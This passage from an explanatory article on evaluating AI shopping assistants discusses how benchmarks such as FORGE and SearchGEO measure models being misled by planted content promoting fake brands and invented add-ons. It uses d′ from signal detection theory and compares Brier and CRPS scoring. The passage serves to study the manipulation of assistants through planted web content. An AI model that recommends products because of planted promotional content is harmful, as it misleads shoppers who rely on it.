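Model B looks three times as safe if we consider only the fake brands. But it also turns away most of the genuine ones. The last row is a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. To calculate it, researchers convert each rate to a *z*-score, its position on a standard bell curve, and subtract:

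*d*′ = *z*(rate for genuine brands) − *z*(rate for fake brands)

This measure is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 for model A and −0.25 − (−1.13) = 0.88 for model B. A value of zero means that the model accepts fake and genuine brands at the same rate. Model A accepts more fake brands than B, but it distinguishes them from genuine ones better. B accepts fewer fakes because it has a higher threshold for accepting any new name. If a developer raised A's threshold until it accepted only 13% of fake brands, the same share as B, it would still accept about 66% of genuine ones, compared with B's 40%.

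This doesn't make A the better assistant for every purpose. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new brands are fake. A would accept 81 genuine brands and 4 fake ones, while B would accept 36 genuine brands and about 1.3 fake ones. Choosing B avoids 2.7 fake brands but rejects 45 more genuine ones, or about 17 for each fake avoided. Rejecting that many genuine brands is too strict for lunch boxes, but it might be reasonable for medical supplements.

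FORGE can't provide *d*′ because it has no genuine new brands for comparison. SearchGEO's small test of add-ons for the assistant OpenClaw comes closer. Sonnet 4.6 rejected all ten invented add-ons but also gave no useful recommendation from clean pages, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted the inventions and answered the clean questions well. Their fooled rates were 0% and 100%, but on a rough calculation both have a *d*′ of zero. (A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite *z*-score, so researchers usually add half an answer to each count first.)

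If larger models are more willing to accept new brands of every kind, their fooled rate will rise with size even if their judgement improves. The strong form of the claim would then be true as stated, but a shopper might still be better off with the larger model.

### When a different score reverses the trend

Merrill and colleagues found a case in which the scoring rule alone determined whether capability helped or hurt. Their models read reports from a simulated strategy game and predicted quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or population several turns ahead. Each forecast gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

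They scored these forecasts in two ways. The Brier score takes one threshold, such as whether the treasury will exceed a certain amount, and squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up that penalty over every possible threshold. In forecasts of four kinds of quantity that often collapsed during the game, more capable models did better on the Brier score (correlation +0.50) but worse on CRPS (−0.50).

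In a made-up example of how this can happen, two forecasters both give a 70% chance that a treasury will exceed 100 coins. One gives a 10% chance that it will exceed 200, and the other a 10% chance that it will exceed 5,000. The treasury then falls to 50. Both get the same Brier score at the threshold of 100, but CRPS penalises the second far more for putting 10% on values above 5,000. More capable models tended to behave like the second forecaster. They detected rapid growth and raised the top of their range, so their forecasts were further off when the growth ended.

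Planted content could produce a similar reversal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a larger model names Tarnwick in 50% of its answers and puts it first in 10%, while a smaller one names it in 40% and puts it first in 30%. The larger model is easier to mislead if we count mentions, but much harder if we count first places. In FORGE, ranking the twelve models by mentions gives almost the same order as ranking them by first places (the rank correlation is about 0.97), so the choice between those two measures can't explain why FORGE and SearchGEO rank the models so differently.
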